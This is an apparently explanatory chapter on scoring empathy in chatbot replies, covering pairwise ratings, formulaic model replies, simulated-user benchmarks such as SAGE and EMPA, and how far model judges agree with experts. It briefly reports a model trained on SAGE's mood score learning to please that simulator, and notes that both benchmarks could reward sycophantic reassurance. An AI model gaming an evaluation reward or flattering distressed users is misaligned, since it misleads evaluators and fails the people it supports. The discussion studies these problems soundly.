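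### Choosing the better of two replies

Raters can also make pairwise comparisons between replies to the same message. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns many such choices into one number per writer, where a writer may be a person or a language model. It gives each writer *i* a strength θᵢ and assumes that:

P(raters prefer *i* to *j*) = exp(θᵢ) ÷ (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. *HEART* uses this model for emotional support and converts the strengths into Elo-style ratings:

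Elo rating = 1500 + 400 × (θᵢ − average θ) ÷ ln 10

Suppose raters prefer model A's reply to model B's in 64 comparisons out of 100. The odds are 64 ÷ 36 = 1.78, and the difference between the two models' strengths is the natural logarithm of the odds, about 0.575. Multiplying by 400 and dividing by ln 10 (about 2.303) gives a gap of 100 points. The formula 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−100/400)) converts that gap back to the preference rate of 0.64.

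The model also predicts results for pairs that nobody has compared. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, raters should prefer A to C about 76% of the time. If they prefer C, a single scale doesn't describe their choices. That could happen if B's main strength was warmth and C's was noticing details, and raters weighted different qualities in different pairings.

Chess federations don't fit all the games at once. They update ratings after each game, using a rule that *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) also applies to language models:

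new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much each result can change the ratings. Suppose A and B both start at 1500, K is 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, A rises to 1516 and B drops to 1484. B's win then counts for slightly more because B was rated lower, and B finishes about 3 points ahead. If B had won first, A would finish ahead. Letting order matter makes sense for chess players, whose strength changes over time, but not for a fixed set of replies. The fact-checking study therefore adds a Bradley–Terry fit, which ignores the order and would rate A and B equally.

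Unlike a 1-to-5 scale, forced choice cancels out differences between strict and lenient raters. It can also separate two replies that would both get a 4 on the scale.

The main drawback of comparing replies in pairs is that the ratings are relative, so they don't show how empathetic any reply is in absolute terms. A forced choice also doesn't record how much more empathetic the chosen reply is. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of writers, and ten writers already make 45 pairs.

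*HEART* tries to capture the size of each win by having judges score it from 1 to 5 and giving bigger wins more weight in the fit. As a result, a 100-point gap in ratings no longer has to mean a 64% chance of being preferred. For example, if A wins four comparisons with B by the smallest margin and loses a fifth by the largest, A has 4 units of weight in its favour and 5 against, so it gets the lower rating despite winning 80% of the time.

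Ties also complicate comparisons between model judges and experts. *MindTailor* (2026), which tests a system that adapts emotional support to a person's earlier posts, converted experts' ratings and rankings into wins, losses and ties to compare them with model judges' choices. The judges agreed with the experts in 49% to 69% of cases with ties included, and in 58% to 77% without them. Part of that rise occurs because even random choices agree more often with two options than with three.

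A model judge may also favour a reply because of its position. *Who can we trust?* (2026), a study of model judges, corrects for this before fitting a Bradley–Terry model. It also uses the judge's probabilities instead of just its choices, which preserves near-ties. For example, if a judge gives a reply a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the average is 60%.

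### Readers rate models' replies above people's

By 2024, models were already scoring higher than people on rating scales. *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (Lee, Suh and colleagues, 2024) used 15 Reddit posts about parenting, relationships and work. Three models and a research assistant trained in psychology each wrote a reply to every post, and 193 people rated the replies from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

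| Writer | Average empathy rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, told to show high empathy | 4.14 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.09 |
| Llama 2 | 4.09 |
| Mistral | 3.70 |
| Research assistant | 3.41 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, told to show low empathy | 2.21 |

Asking GPT-4 Turbo for more empathy made no significant difference. It may already have been writing as empathetically as it could, or its ratings may already have been near the top of the scale. The comparison with people is narrow because one person wrote all the human replies.

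In a second study, with 120 posts and no human writers, Lee and colleagues found that higher ratings were associated with words such as "sorry", "really sorry" and "valid", and with a broken-heart emoji. Mistral's replies again had the lowest ratings, but they were also the shortest, averaging 137 words compared with 186 for GPT-4 Turbo and 219 for Llama 2, so length may explain some of the difference between models.

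Later research has made the overall result much more secure. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) recruited writers with degrees in psychology or related fields, whose replies averaged 3.71, while those of three models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. Gueorguieva and colleagues also cite two reviews, one in which all 19 effects favoured AI and another in which 13 of the 15 studies did.

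### Ten tactics and one template

Gueorguieva and colleagues divided the language of empathetic replies into ten tactics to find out what people liked so much about the models' writing. The table illustrates these tactics with things one might write to the tenant.

| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| Emotional expression | "I'm so sorry to hear this." |
| Empowerment | "You've got the strength to see this through." |
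| Validation | "Anyone would be angry." |
| Information | "Damp can make chest problems worse." |
| Paraphrasing | "He laughed when you asked for help." |
| Reappraisal | "None of this was your fault." |
| Self-disclosure | "My landlord ignored me too." |
| Advice | "Write to the council." |
| Assistance | "I can help you with the letter." |
| Questioning | "How is she now?" |

The first study covered 290 replies by 27 human writers and 303 by GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, all answering Reddit posts. Human annotators marked which phrase used which tactic. The second study took 1,000 new posts and compared 2,962 replies by GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 with the most upvoted Reddit comment of at least 100 words on each post. This was too much text to mark by hand, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked it. Its labels matched the human ones from the first study moderately well, with an average F1 of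 .70, but F1 was only .59 for validation and .45 for reappraisal.

The models relied on a few tactics. In the second study, between 95% and 99.8% of each model's replies contained paraphrasing, and between 89% and 96% contained validation. In the first study, none of the models' replies disclosed a personal experience, and at most 11% asked a question. Of the Reddit comments, 68% included self-disclosure.

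The order was also predictable. Gueorguieva and colleagues gave each tactic a letter, so that each reply became a string of letters, and searched for a pattern that fitted as many replies as possible. The resulting template goes like this:

1. Perhaps an emotional expression.
2. Paraphrasing and validation, in any order.
3. Perhaps another emotional expression, or some empowerment.
4. Advice, information and paraphrasing, in any order.
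5. A run of validation, emotional expression, empowerment or reappraisal, then another run like step 4, and so on.

Short replies can stop before the end of the template. The template may cover only part of a longer reply, so the table gives both the share of replies that fit the template and the average proportion of a fitting reply that it covers.

| Writer | Replies that fit | Share of a fitting reply covered |
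|---|---|---|
| *First study* | | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Human writers with relevant degrees | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| *Second study* | | |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 | 59.9% | 81.1% |
| Reddit users | 6.4% | 90.3% |

The second study is the fairer test because the researchers had built the template from the first study's replies. The models' replies fit the template less often in the second study, but still about ten times as often as Reddit users' replies did.

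The template is fairly loose. After the opening, steps 4 and 5 together allow seven of the ten tactics in almost any order. To fit the template, a reply mostly has to start by paraphrasing or validating, then avoid questions, self-disclosure and offers of help. The opening accounts for most of the gap between the models and Reddit users. Steps 1 to 4 alone fit 12% of Reddit users' comments and between 62% and 88% of the models' replies.

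The human figures also depend heavily on who is writing and why. The first study's instructions suggested that writers might start by identifying the narrator's feelings, which is close to asking for the template's opening. Gueorguieva and colleagues acknowledge that some of these writers may also have used AI. The Reddit users, by contrast, had no instructions to be empathetic. A fairer comparison would give people and models the same instructions.

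Newer models seem to have similar habits. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* had four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, play the supporter 100 times each. It measured the distance (one minus cosine similarity) between each message and the most similar one in another conversation about the same scenario. The average was between 0.18 and 0.20 for the models and about 0.44 for a random sample of human conversations. Part of this gap is expected because the human messages came from many people, while each model's came from one system answering the same scenario 20 times. Users still receive these similar messages, though, because millions of them talk to the same few models.

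### What does a rubric reward?

A rubric that gives one point for validation and one for paraphrasing would give both points to nearly every model reply in the second study, so the models' scores would barely differ. The scores also wouldn't show whether the models had understood anyone. "It sounds like you rang your landlord four times" and "He laughed at you while your daughter was getting ill" both count as paraphrasing, but only the second mentions what hurt the tenant most.

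The template scores somewhat lower on EPITOME, because a reply that asks no questions gets 0 for explorations and can score at most 4 out of 6. That maximum is still far above the 1.09 that TalkLife's human supporters averaged.

A researcher could test whether a score measures fit by scoring each reply twice, first under the message it answers and then under a stranger's message. A reply that says "He laughed at you" should lose most of its points when the stranger is grieving for a dog. If the average score barely falls, the rubric or the judge is mostly rewarding style. Hiding the post from Sharma and colleagues' classifier had only a small effect, which suggests that the classifier would do badly on this test.

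People may like the template because it works. It is sensible to show understanding before giving advice, and Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that models may have learned an effective set of behaviours from people. They also point out that the replies do refer to the person's situation. The writers with relevant degrees fitted the template much more often than Reddit users did. In the practice conversations, the top-scoring tenth of human supporters also sounded more alike than a random sample did, but a model chose that tenth using a rubric, so the similarity may partly reflect what the rubric rewards.

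The defence is plausible, but the ratings can't establish it, because the models' replies are fluent as well as formulaic and raters may be responding to the fluency. A better test would be to reorder a reply's sentences so that the advice comes before the validation, and check whether the ratings drop.

Even if the template works once, it may not keep working. Each rater in Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study saw between four and eight replies, from a mix of people and models. The researchers expect people to notice the pattern after several interactions. A tenant who wrote to the same chatbot every week would soon see it more often than any of the raters did.

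## How is empathy scored over a whole conversation?

A reply can score well on its own but be wrong for that point in the conversation. Suppose the tenant tells a chatbot about the damp and it gives a decent reply: "That sounds exhausting, and your anger makes sense." If it sends nearly the same reply after each of her next three messages, a rubric that scores each reply separately could give all four the same mark. By the fourth, she would probably suspect that the chatbot wasn't responding to what she wrote.

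Other failures also depend on timing. The tenant's anger might turn into guilt about her daughter while the chatbot keeps validating the anger. Or the chatbot might set out her legal options immediately, though she won't want them until she has finished her story.

In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) calculated how often a tactic used in one turn was repeated in the next. They used the ten tactics, such as validation and advice, that Gueorguieva and colleagues had found in single replies. In real emotional conversations, the rate was 0.27 for human supporters and between 0.50 and 0.56 for three models from 2023. The models gave advice in 64% to 89% of their turns and asked questions in only 25% to 34%, while people asked questions in 42%. BERTScore, which compares the meaning of consecutive turns, was almost the same for models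 and people, so it would have missed the difference in repetition.

Some of this repetition is expected because the tactics are common. A model that gives advice in 80% of its turns, regardless of what it did before, will repeat it 80% of the time. But Zhan and colleagues also found that the models, unlike people, were much more likely to use a tactic if the previous turn had contained it. More repetition was weakly correlated with less willingness to use the chatbot again (−.29).

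To score whole conversations, researchers need someone for the model to talk to. People in real distress are hard to recruit, and none of them can have the same conversation with two different models. Researchers therefore often use a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the person in distress.

### SAGE: a simulated user with a mood score

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, present a test from Tencent called SAGE, in which the simulated user keeps a running score of its character's mood. The "sentient agent" of the title is an ordinary language model following prompts. For each conversation, it receives four things:

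- a persona, with a name, age, job, hobbies and way of speaking
- a background, which sets out what happened and which kinds of reply would raise or lower the character's mood
- a goal, which in these tests is a heart-to-heart talk
- a hidden intention, which is what the character really wants and may hint at but not reveal

The 100 scenarios cover eight hidden intentions. Some characters want practical advice, some want a listener, and some want help thinking about their own part in events. The tested model is given none of this information. Its only instruction is to be an emotionally intelligent conversational partner.

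After each reply from the tested model, the simulated user works out what the reply was trying to convey, whether that fits the hidden intention, and what the character would think and feel. It then raises or lowers the character's mood score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points, and writes the character's next message in a tone that suits the new score. The character says thank you and leaves if the score reaches 100, and gives up if it drops below 10. The score at the end of the conversation is the result.

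In this invented example, the tenant starts at 40, and her hidden intention is for someone to feel what she felt, not just comfort her.

| Turn | The model's reply | Her private reaction | Change | Mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Write to him about the repairs and keep a copy." | I didn't ask for that. | −6 | 34 |
| 2 | "I'm sorry. That sounds really hard." | Anyone could say that. | −2 | 32 |
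| 3 | "He laughed at you while you were trying to protect your daughter." | Yes, that's what hurt. | +9 | 41 |
| 4 | "And you had to sit with that all through Christmas, frightened for her." | Somebody understands. | +8 | 49 |

The final score is 49. The last two replies gained 17 points, but 8 of those only recovered what the first two had lost. If her hidden intention had been to get practical advice, the first reply would probably have raised her mood. The final score doesn't show how her mood changed along the way, so a conversation that climbed slowly from 40 to 49 without any mistakes would get the same score.

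In an example from Zhang, Ma and colleagues, a lonely collector asks whether the model has ever felt that something was missing. His mood starts at 40 and then changes depending on which model replies. It rises to 50 after a short reply from GPT-4o-Latest and to 45 after a list of "gaps" and exercises from o3. It falls to 35 when DeepSeek-R1 claims to know the feeling, and to 30 when Gemini 2.5 Pro compares his loneliness to a missing link in its knowledge base.

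These reactions are believable, but it takes more than that to show that the scores match what people feel.

### Checking a model against itself

Zhang, Ma and colleagues report that the mood score correlated at .82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire that counselling researchers use to assess how well a helper understands and respects a client. The mood score also correlated at .79 with ratings of how natural, attentive and emotionally connected the conversations were.

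DeepSeek-V3 answered the inventory's 12 statements in place of a real client, after reading the simulated user's private thoughts. By default, DeepSeek-V3 also played that user, and it wrote those thoughts in the same step in which it chose the change in mood. The .82 therefore shows that DeepSeek-V3 gives consistent numbers when it reads its own account of a feeling, but not whether a real person would have felt that way.

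The .79 has a similar problem, because DeepSeek-V3 also gave those ratings. This time it read the conversations instead of the private thoughts, but the conversations included the character's own messages, which get warmer or colder with the mood score. DeepSeek-V3 could have picked up the score from the tone of those messages.

*Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) warns that a model's inner state may not reflect what people experience, which it calls the "simulator gap". But it also credits SAGE with having been calibrated against relationship scales designed for humans, even though a model supplied the answers.

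In a smaller check, four human annotators looked at 100 points in the conversations, with the same information as SAGE, and judged whether the character's mood should rise or fall. SAGE matched an individual annotator's judgment 85.3% of the time on average and the majority judgment 90.0% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other 78.5% of the time on average.

This is the best evidence for SAGE, but it covers only the direction of each change, and the final score also depends on the size. A simulated user that added 9 points for a platitude and 2 for a real insight could pass this test. The annotators were also guessing how somebody else would feel.

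The size of the changes depends on which model plays the user. The average final score across the tested models was 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3, 58.3 with Gemini 2.5 and 64.8 with GPT-4o. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that GPT-4o too readily rewarded lines such as "Everything will be fine!" The rankings changed much less, with correlations between .84 and .94. A SAGE score of 60 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the simulator, but a large lead over another model on the same simulator is probably meaningful.

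### Is SAGE independent of general helpfulness?

Zhang, Ma and colleagues compared SAGE's ranking with Arena's, which is based on visitors' votes. They concluded that social cognition is "orthogonal to generic helpfulness". "Orthogonal" normally means unrelated, which would imply a correlation near zero between the two rankings.

This can be tested with their own figures. The table ranks the 11 models in their main comparison by score on each list, and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks.

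| Model | Arena rank | SAGE rank | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| o3 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-Latest | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 4 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Think | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Think | 6 | 7 | −1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 7 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10 | 11 | −1 | 1 |
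| o4-mini | 11 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 70. *Spearman's rank correlation*, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, is then:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 70) ÷ (11 × (11² − 1)) = 1 − 420 ÷ 1,320 = 0.68

The two lists are clearly related. More than half of the disagreement comes from GPT-4.1, which moves from eighth to second. Without it, the correlation would be 0.85. For all 18 models on SAGE's full leaderboard, the correlation is 0.77.

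With only eleven models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.68 correlation runs from roughly 0.14 to 0.91. SAGE could well measure something that Arena misses, and GPT-4.1's jump may be a real example. The wide spread of SAGE scores on the full list, from 79.9 for GPT-4o-Latest to 19.1 for Qwen2.5-72B, isn't evidence that SAGE is independent of Arena, because the two use different scales.

### EMPA: the right kind of help

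SAGE's single score can't distinguish a model that gave too little help from one that gave the wrong kind. EMPA, published in March 2026, was designed to make that distinction.

*EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) started with long, real conversations collected by a professional team of crowd workers. A model picked out the passages that called for empathy and extracted their psychological features. A manual check of 200 samples found this 91% accurate. A model then used the features to write a new character and crisis, so the type of problem comes from real conversations but the person who has it is fictional.

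One character, a 23-year-old called Lin Xiaoyue, has quit her job to study for a graduate entrance exam, but her mock exam scores have stopped improving. She wants someone to understand why the goal matters to her. She doesn't need study tips, and slogans such as "Hard work always pays off" irritate her. The benchmark uses 30 such scenarios from a pool of more than 1,000, and half of its characters are hard to win over.

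In EMPA, a judge scores the tested model's replies to a simulated user, and a director can bring up one of the simulated user's memories, change the pace or end the conversation.

Before the conversation, the judge rates how much the character needs understanding (cognitive), emotional recognition (affective), and help in feeling able to act (proactive). These ratings become three negative numbers, and the aim is to bring them to zero. Suppose the tenant starts at −8, −24 and −6, so she mostly needs somebody to recognise her feelings. Her distance from zero is √(8² + 24² + 6²) = 26, by Pythagoras' theorem in three dimensions.

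The judge then marks the replies in each area. Competent help earns 1 point and a real breakthrough earns 3. An ordinary fault costs 2 points and a severe one costs 4 or 5. EMPA counts only the part of the marks that points from the person's current state towards zero:

effective work = (8 × cognitive + 24 × affective + 6 × proactive) ÷ 26

| Reply to the tenant | Cognitive | Affective | Proactive | Effective work |
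|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the humiliation she hasn't mentioned | 0 | +3 | 0 | +2.77 |
| Frees her from the fear of confronting him | 0 | 0 | +3 | +0.69 |
| Acknowledges her anger in flowery, empty prose | −2 | −1 | −2 | −2.00 |

The first two replies would each score 3 points in a simple total, but EMPA gives the reply about her humiliation four times as much credit as the other because it meets her main need.

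The rubric penalises performed empathy, such as the reply in flowery prose. A reply loses points in all three areas for too many metaphors, descriptions of gestures and literary padding, even if it also earns some for recognising a feeling. The judge has to quote the words that justify each mark, and it is told to expect negative marks as the norm because model judges tend to be lenient.

EMPA adds the marks to the person's three numbers, so the direction that counts as progress changes during the conversation. Once the tenant's −24 has reached zero, more comfort gets no credit. If the number goes above zero, the formula treats further comfort as a step in the wrong direction. This is a good way to catch repeated reassurance, though real needs may not diminish so predictably.

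In EMPA, a conversation succeeds if the total effective work is large enough and the person either ends with a remaining need near zero or has had steady help in the right direction. EMPA also calculates an overall score, weighted 40% for outcome, 20% for efficiency and 40% for stability. Stability covers how consistently the replies pointed in the right direction and how few penalties they received. Scores can exceed 100 because a model can do more than the starting need required.

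| Model | Outcome | Efficiency | Stability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 113 | 121 | 94 | 107.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 104 | 104 | 94 | 99.8 |
| Seed 2.0 | 104 | 60 | 85 | 87.6 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 23 | 41 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1 | 28 | 16 | 12.2 |

These are five of the 16 models on the leaderboard. Seed 2.0 did as well as Gemini 3 on outcome but took much longer. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues describe such models as stuck in "validation loops", repeatedly soothing the user without helping them move on. They blame cautious safety training, but they didn't compare models before and after it.

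The efficiency score has a flaw, visible in the bottom row, where Qwen 3 8B beat GPT-4o on efficiency despite achieving almost nothing. One of the three efficiency measures compares the length of the path with the straight-line distance between its ends, so a model that heads straight in the wrong direction scores well on it. That measure accounts for nearly half of Qwen's 12.2 points.

### Does EMPA's scoring do what it should?

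Zhang, Zhan and colleagues tested the scoring by keeping 251 replies unchanged and reversing some of the character's priorities, so that help that had suited the character no longer did. The score fell in 72.5% of cases, by 1.22 on average from a starting average of 2.61. The median fall was only 0.17, so the change made little or no difference for about half of the replies.

The scores would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because the priorities are part of the formula and the test included only replies that had originally scored above zero. The test confirms that the score depends on the character's stated needs, which a score based on surface warmth would not.

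They also replaced 98 replies with platitudes, motivational slogans or psychological jargon. The score fell in 81.6% of cases. The judge's marks without the geometry fell in 85.9%, so the rubric's penalties seem enough to catch empty replies. A version of the score that measured only a reply's strength, not its direction, usually rated the empty replies higher than the originals.

The paper calls these swaps "sycophancy attacks", but an empty reply isn't the same as a sycophantic one. For example, a model that told Lin Xiaoyue she was certain to pass would be sycophantic without using any platitudes.

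Both methods could reward sycophancy. In 11 of SAGE's 100 scenarios, the character's hidden intention is to hear that they are not at fault, and a model that tells them so should score higher whether or not it is true. EMPA's judge marks replies from the character's point of view, and Lin Xiaoyue wants to hear that quitting her job was worth it, which a friend might reasonably doubt.

### What each method can detect

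If a model keeps reassuring the tenant, SAGE might show her mood levelling off, and her private thoughts might explain why. EMPA would show that her need for recognition had been met but her other needs had not. SAGE is better at testing whether a model can discover an unstated wish, since its characters must not reveal their hidden intentions. EMPA gives a more useful diagnosis, but it relies on a judge to score a person's needs before that person has said anything.

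Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the scoring criteria should change from turn to turn. They trained a model, partly on people's choices between replies, to write a new rubric for each turn. Its rubrics gave most weight to feelings early in a conversation and to understanding from about the eighth turn.

They then used those rubrics to train chatbots, and tested the chatbots on SAGE and EMPA with three judges. All four models in the table are versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. RLVER and MICA are earlier training methods, and CARE(R) is RLVER with the new rubrics.

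| Model | SAGE: DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SAGE: Gemini 2.5 Pro | SAGE: GPT-5.5 | EMPA: DeepSeek-V4-Pro | EMPA: Gemini 2.5 Pro | EMPA: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 9.1 | 7.6 | 31.9 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 23.0 |
| RLVER | 46.5 | 53.1 | 65.0 | 26.1 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| MICA | 79.0 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 52.1 | 28.1 | 25.4 |
| CARE(R) | 91.4 | 98.9 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 83.5 | 38.4 |

The choice of judge matters enormously on EMPA, where CARE(R) scores anywhere from 38 to 96. It still comes first every time.

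*RLVER* (2025) used SAGE's final mood score as a training reward, so the model learned to please SAGE's simulated user. The trained model's SAGE score rose by at least 33 points with every judge. On EMPA, its score rose with one judge but was slightly lower than the untrained model's with the other two. If both tests measure empathy over a conversation, their results should agree more closely on whether a model has improved. They probably differ because the model learned what SAGE's characters like, which only partly matches what EMPA's judges look for.

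Huang and colleagues also asked 15 people with backgrounds in psychology to choose the best of three replies. They picked CARE(R) 51.5% of the time, RLVER 24.6% and MICA 23.9%. This supports the claim that CARE(R) is better. But they chose RLVER and MICA about equally often, although MICA scored well above RLVER on SAGE with every judge. They compared single replies, so they may have missed differences that build up over a conversation, or people may not notice the gap on SAGE.

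### How closely do simulated users resemble real ones?

The best direct comparisons of simulated users with people come from practical tasks. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 31 simulated users and 451 people worked through the same 165 tasks with the same AI agent. The simulated users varied less than the people and were more cooperative. They gave more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong. They also often gave higher ratings.

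Simulated users may also represent some groups worse than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on shopping tasks. The simulations matched speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least well. Using a different model to play the user changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

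Cooperative simulated users are a particular problem for measuring empathy, because getting a guarded person to open up is part of the skill. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) criticises existing simulators for mostly playing "easy" help-seekers who rarely resist advice or hold anything back. It introduces a more varied simulator trained on posts from Reddit support groups. EMPA's hard-to-please characters address the same weakness.

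*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated user that keeps facts, feelings and deeper vulnerabilities behind five gates. The user begins to share feelings when the model accurately reflects what the user has said, and shares the deepest material only after sustained trust. Rushed advice opens no gates, and a lecture sends the user back one gate. A simulated user playing the tenant might mention the damp at once, but reveal her guilt about her daughter only to a model that had listened well.

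The results from Liu and colleagues' simulator correlated at .993 with a published ranking of companion chatbots. That ranking also came from a simulated user, so the correlation is little evidence of how real people would rate the chatbots. Liu and colleagues also found that replacing their simulator with a prompted general-purpose model barely changed the order of the chatbots but raised all their scores, much as happened with SAGE. They note that earlier comparisons between simulated and real users all come from settings other than emotional companionship.

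Having people play the help-seeker doesn't solve the problem. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026) had experts play difficult clients, and acknowledges that both they and its simulator only approximate people seeking help. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues ran a small pilot where annotators studied one of EMPA's characters and rated each reply as that person would. The annotators disagreed substantially, partly because they couldn't imagine being an elite climber or someone with a rare disease, for example. So the researchers decided not to use human ratings as the ground truth for checking EMPA.

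That is a fair reason to distrust those ratings, but it doesn't justify trusting the judge model more. If people can't tell how a climber would take a reply, we need evidence that a model can. The model's answers may be steadier only because it applies the same stereotype every time.

A better test would have volunteers talk to several chatbots about something that was really bothering them and report how they felt after each reply. Researchers could then run SAGE's emotion update or EMPA's judge on the same conversations and check whether it predicted the reported feelings and how much they changed. Zhan and colleagues already used a collection of emotional conversations with ratings of perceived empathy, so a first attempt might not need new volunteers.

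## How far can the raters be trusted?

EMPA's annotators had to imagine how an elite climber would take a reply, so their disagreement isn't surprising. Raters usually have the easier job of reading a conversation and marking whether the supporter asked questions, showed understanding or gave advice.

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts, a large group of lay raters and three language models rate empathy in 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four collections. Each collection had its own set of questions, with 21 questions in all. One set was EPITOME, and another was the six-behaviour rubric from *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, whose practice platform is named Lend an Ear. Kumar and colleagues' study later appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence,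 according to Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy*.

The researchers measured agreement with *weighted kappa*, which is 1 when the ratings are identical and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two ratings, so on a 5-point scale a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5.

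The table's second column gives the middle value for the three pairs of experts. The last two columns compare the lay raters and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the experts' median score.

| Question | Experts with each other | Lay raters with experts | Gemini with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Empathetic Dialogues* | | | |
| Empathy | .53 | .15 | .35 |
| Relevance | .49 | .56 | .23 |
| Fluency | .28 | .35 | .27 |
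| *EPITOME* | | | |
| Emotional reactions | .53 | .70 | .64 |
| Interpretations | .29 | .37 | .59 |
| Explorations | .76 | .51 | .76 |
| *Perceived Empathy* | | | |
| Six questions on feeling understood, validated, cared for and so on | .55 to .65 | .14 to .20 | .45 to .63 |
| Emotional support | .59 | .33 | .75 |
| Practical advice | .77 | .34 | .74 |
| Effort | .66 | .34 | .70 |
| *Lend an Ear* | | | |
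| Encouraging elaboration | .69 | .43 | .86 |
| Validating emotions | .39 | .32 | .63 |
| Demonstrating understanding | .43 | .14 | .59 |
| Unsolicited advice | .69 | .33 | .66 |
| Turning to oneself | .70 | .37 | .69 |
| Dismissing emotions | .49 | .12 | .17 |

Experts agreed most about things a reader can point to, such as a question or a piece of advice, and less about understanding. On interpretations, agreement between two experts was .62, but their agreement with the third, who had evidently read the question differently, was only .26 and .29.

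Lay raters came closer to the experts than Gemini did on only three of the 21 questions. They also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the questions. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. Of the lay raters, one marked it as validating, one as encouraging the person to say more, one as showing understanding and one as dismissive.

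Gemini did worst at judging whether a reply dismissed someone's emotions, where it barely agreed with the experts. This is serious because a dismissive reply is one of the main things a judge should catch. Kappa can be low when a behaviour is rare, but rarity alone probably doesn't explain Gemini's result, since the experts reached .49 with each other on the same conversations.

### Why compare a judge with expert agreement?

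A judge's agreement with experts is hard to interpret without knowing how well the experts agree with each other, because their agreement indicates how much of a shared standard there is to match. When scoring interpretations, a judge that matched one expert almost perfectly would mostly have learned that expert's habits, and another expert would reject many of its scores.

The usual alternative is to treat the experts' median as the correct answer and report an F1 score. Kumar and colleagues found that F1 depends heavily on the scale. Experts averaged 63.9 on EPITOME's three levels but only 32.0 on a 7-point scale, where a rating close to the median still counts as wrong. Converting the scale to yes or no makes F1 depend on the cutoff. For one question about feeling accepted, it ranged from 45 to 95.

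Across all 21 questions, the median kappa was .58 between experts, .60 between Gemini and the experts, and .33 between lay raters and the experts. The first two figures aren't quite comparable, because Gemini's scores were compared with the median of three experts, which is steadier than any one expert's scores. They therefore don't establish that Gemini reached the experts' level. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, warns about this problem. On one of its three measures, its two experts agreed with each other at .40, while two model judges agreed with the experts' average at .63 and .65.

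A rough calculation corrects for the difference. If three raters all correlate at *r* with each other, a fourth rater of the same quality should correlate with their average at:

r × √(3 ÷ (1 + 2r)) = 0.58 × √(3 ÷ 2.16) = 0.68

This comparison is only approximate, because Kumar and colleagues used kappa and medians instead of correlations and averages. It suggests that Gemini was somewhat less reliable than another expert would have been, but much closer to the experts than the lay raters were.

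It also shows that a very good judge could agree with the experts' average more closely than the experts agree with each other. Expert agreement is a minimum standard rather than a strict ceiling, and it is useful only where the experts agree reasonably well. The experts here had little or no training on the questions, and Kumar and colleagues expect that trained coders would agree more.

Many of the questions also overlap. For eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions, the other answers predicted more than 90% of the variation in an expert's ratings. An expert who thought a reply would make someone feel "seen" nearly always thought it would make them feel "accepted" too. Reporting nine separate scores therefore makes the ratings look more detailed than they are.

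### What the person addressed thinks

Experts can agree with each other and still misjudge how a reply felt to the person who received it. Kumar and colleagues checked this for some of the Perceived Empathy questions, because the people seeking support had rated the replies themselves. On six of the nine questions, lay raters agreed with the support seekers more than experts did. The median kappa was .33 for lay raters and .11 for experts.

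Kumar and colleagues suggest that support seekers and lay raters may both give polite, inflated scores. Kappa falls when one rater is consistently stricter, even if both rank the replies in the same order, so the experts' strictness could explain part of their low kappa. A rank correlation would distinguish strictness from a real difference in taste.

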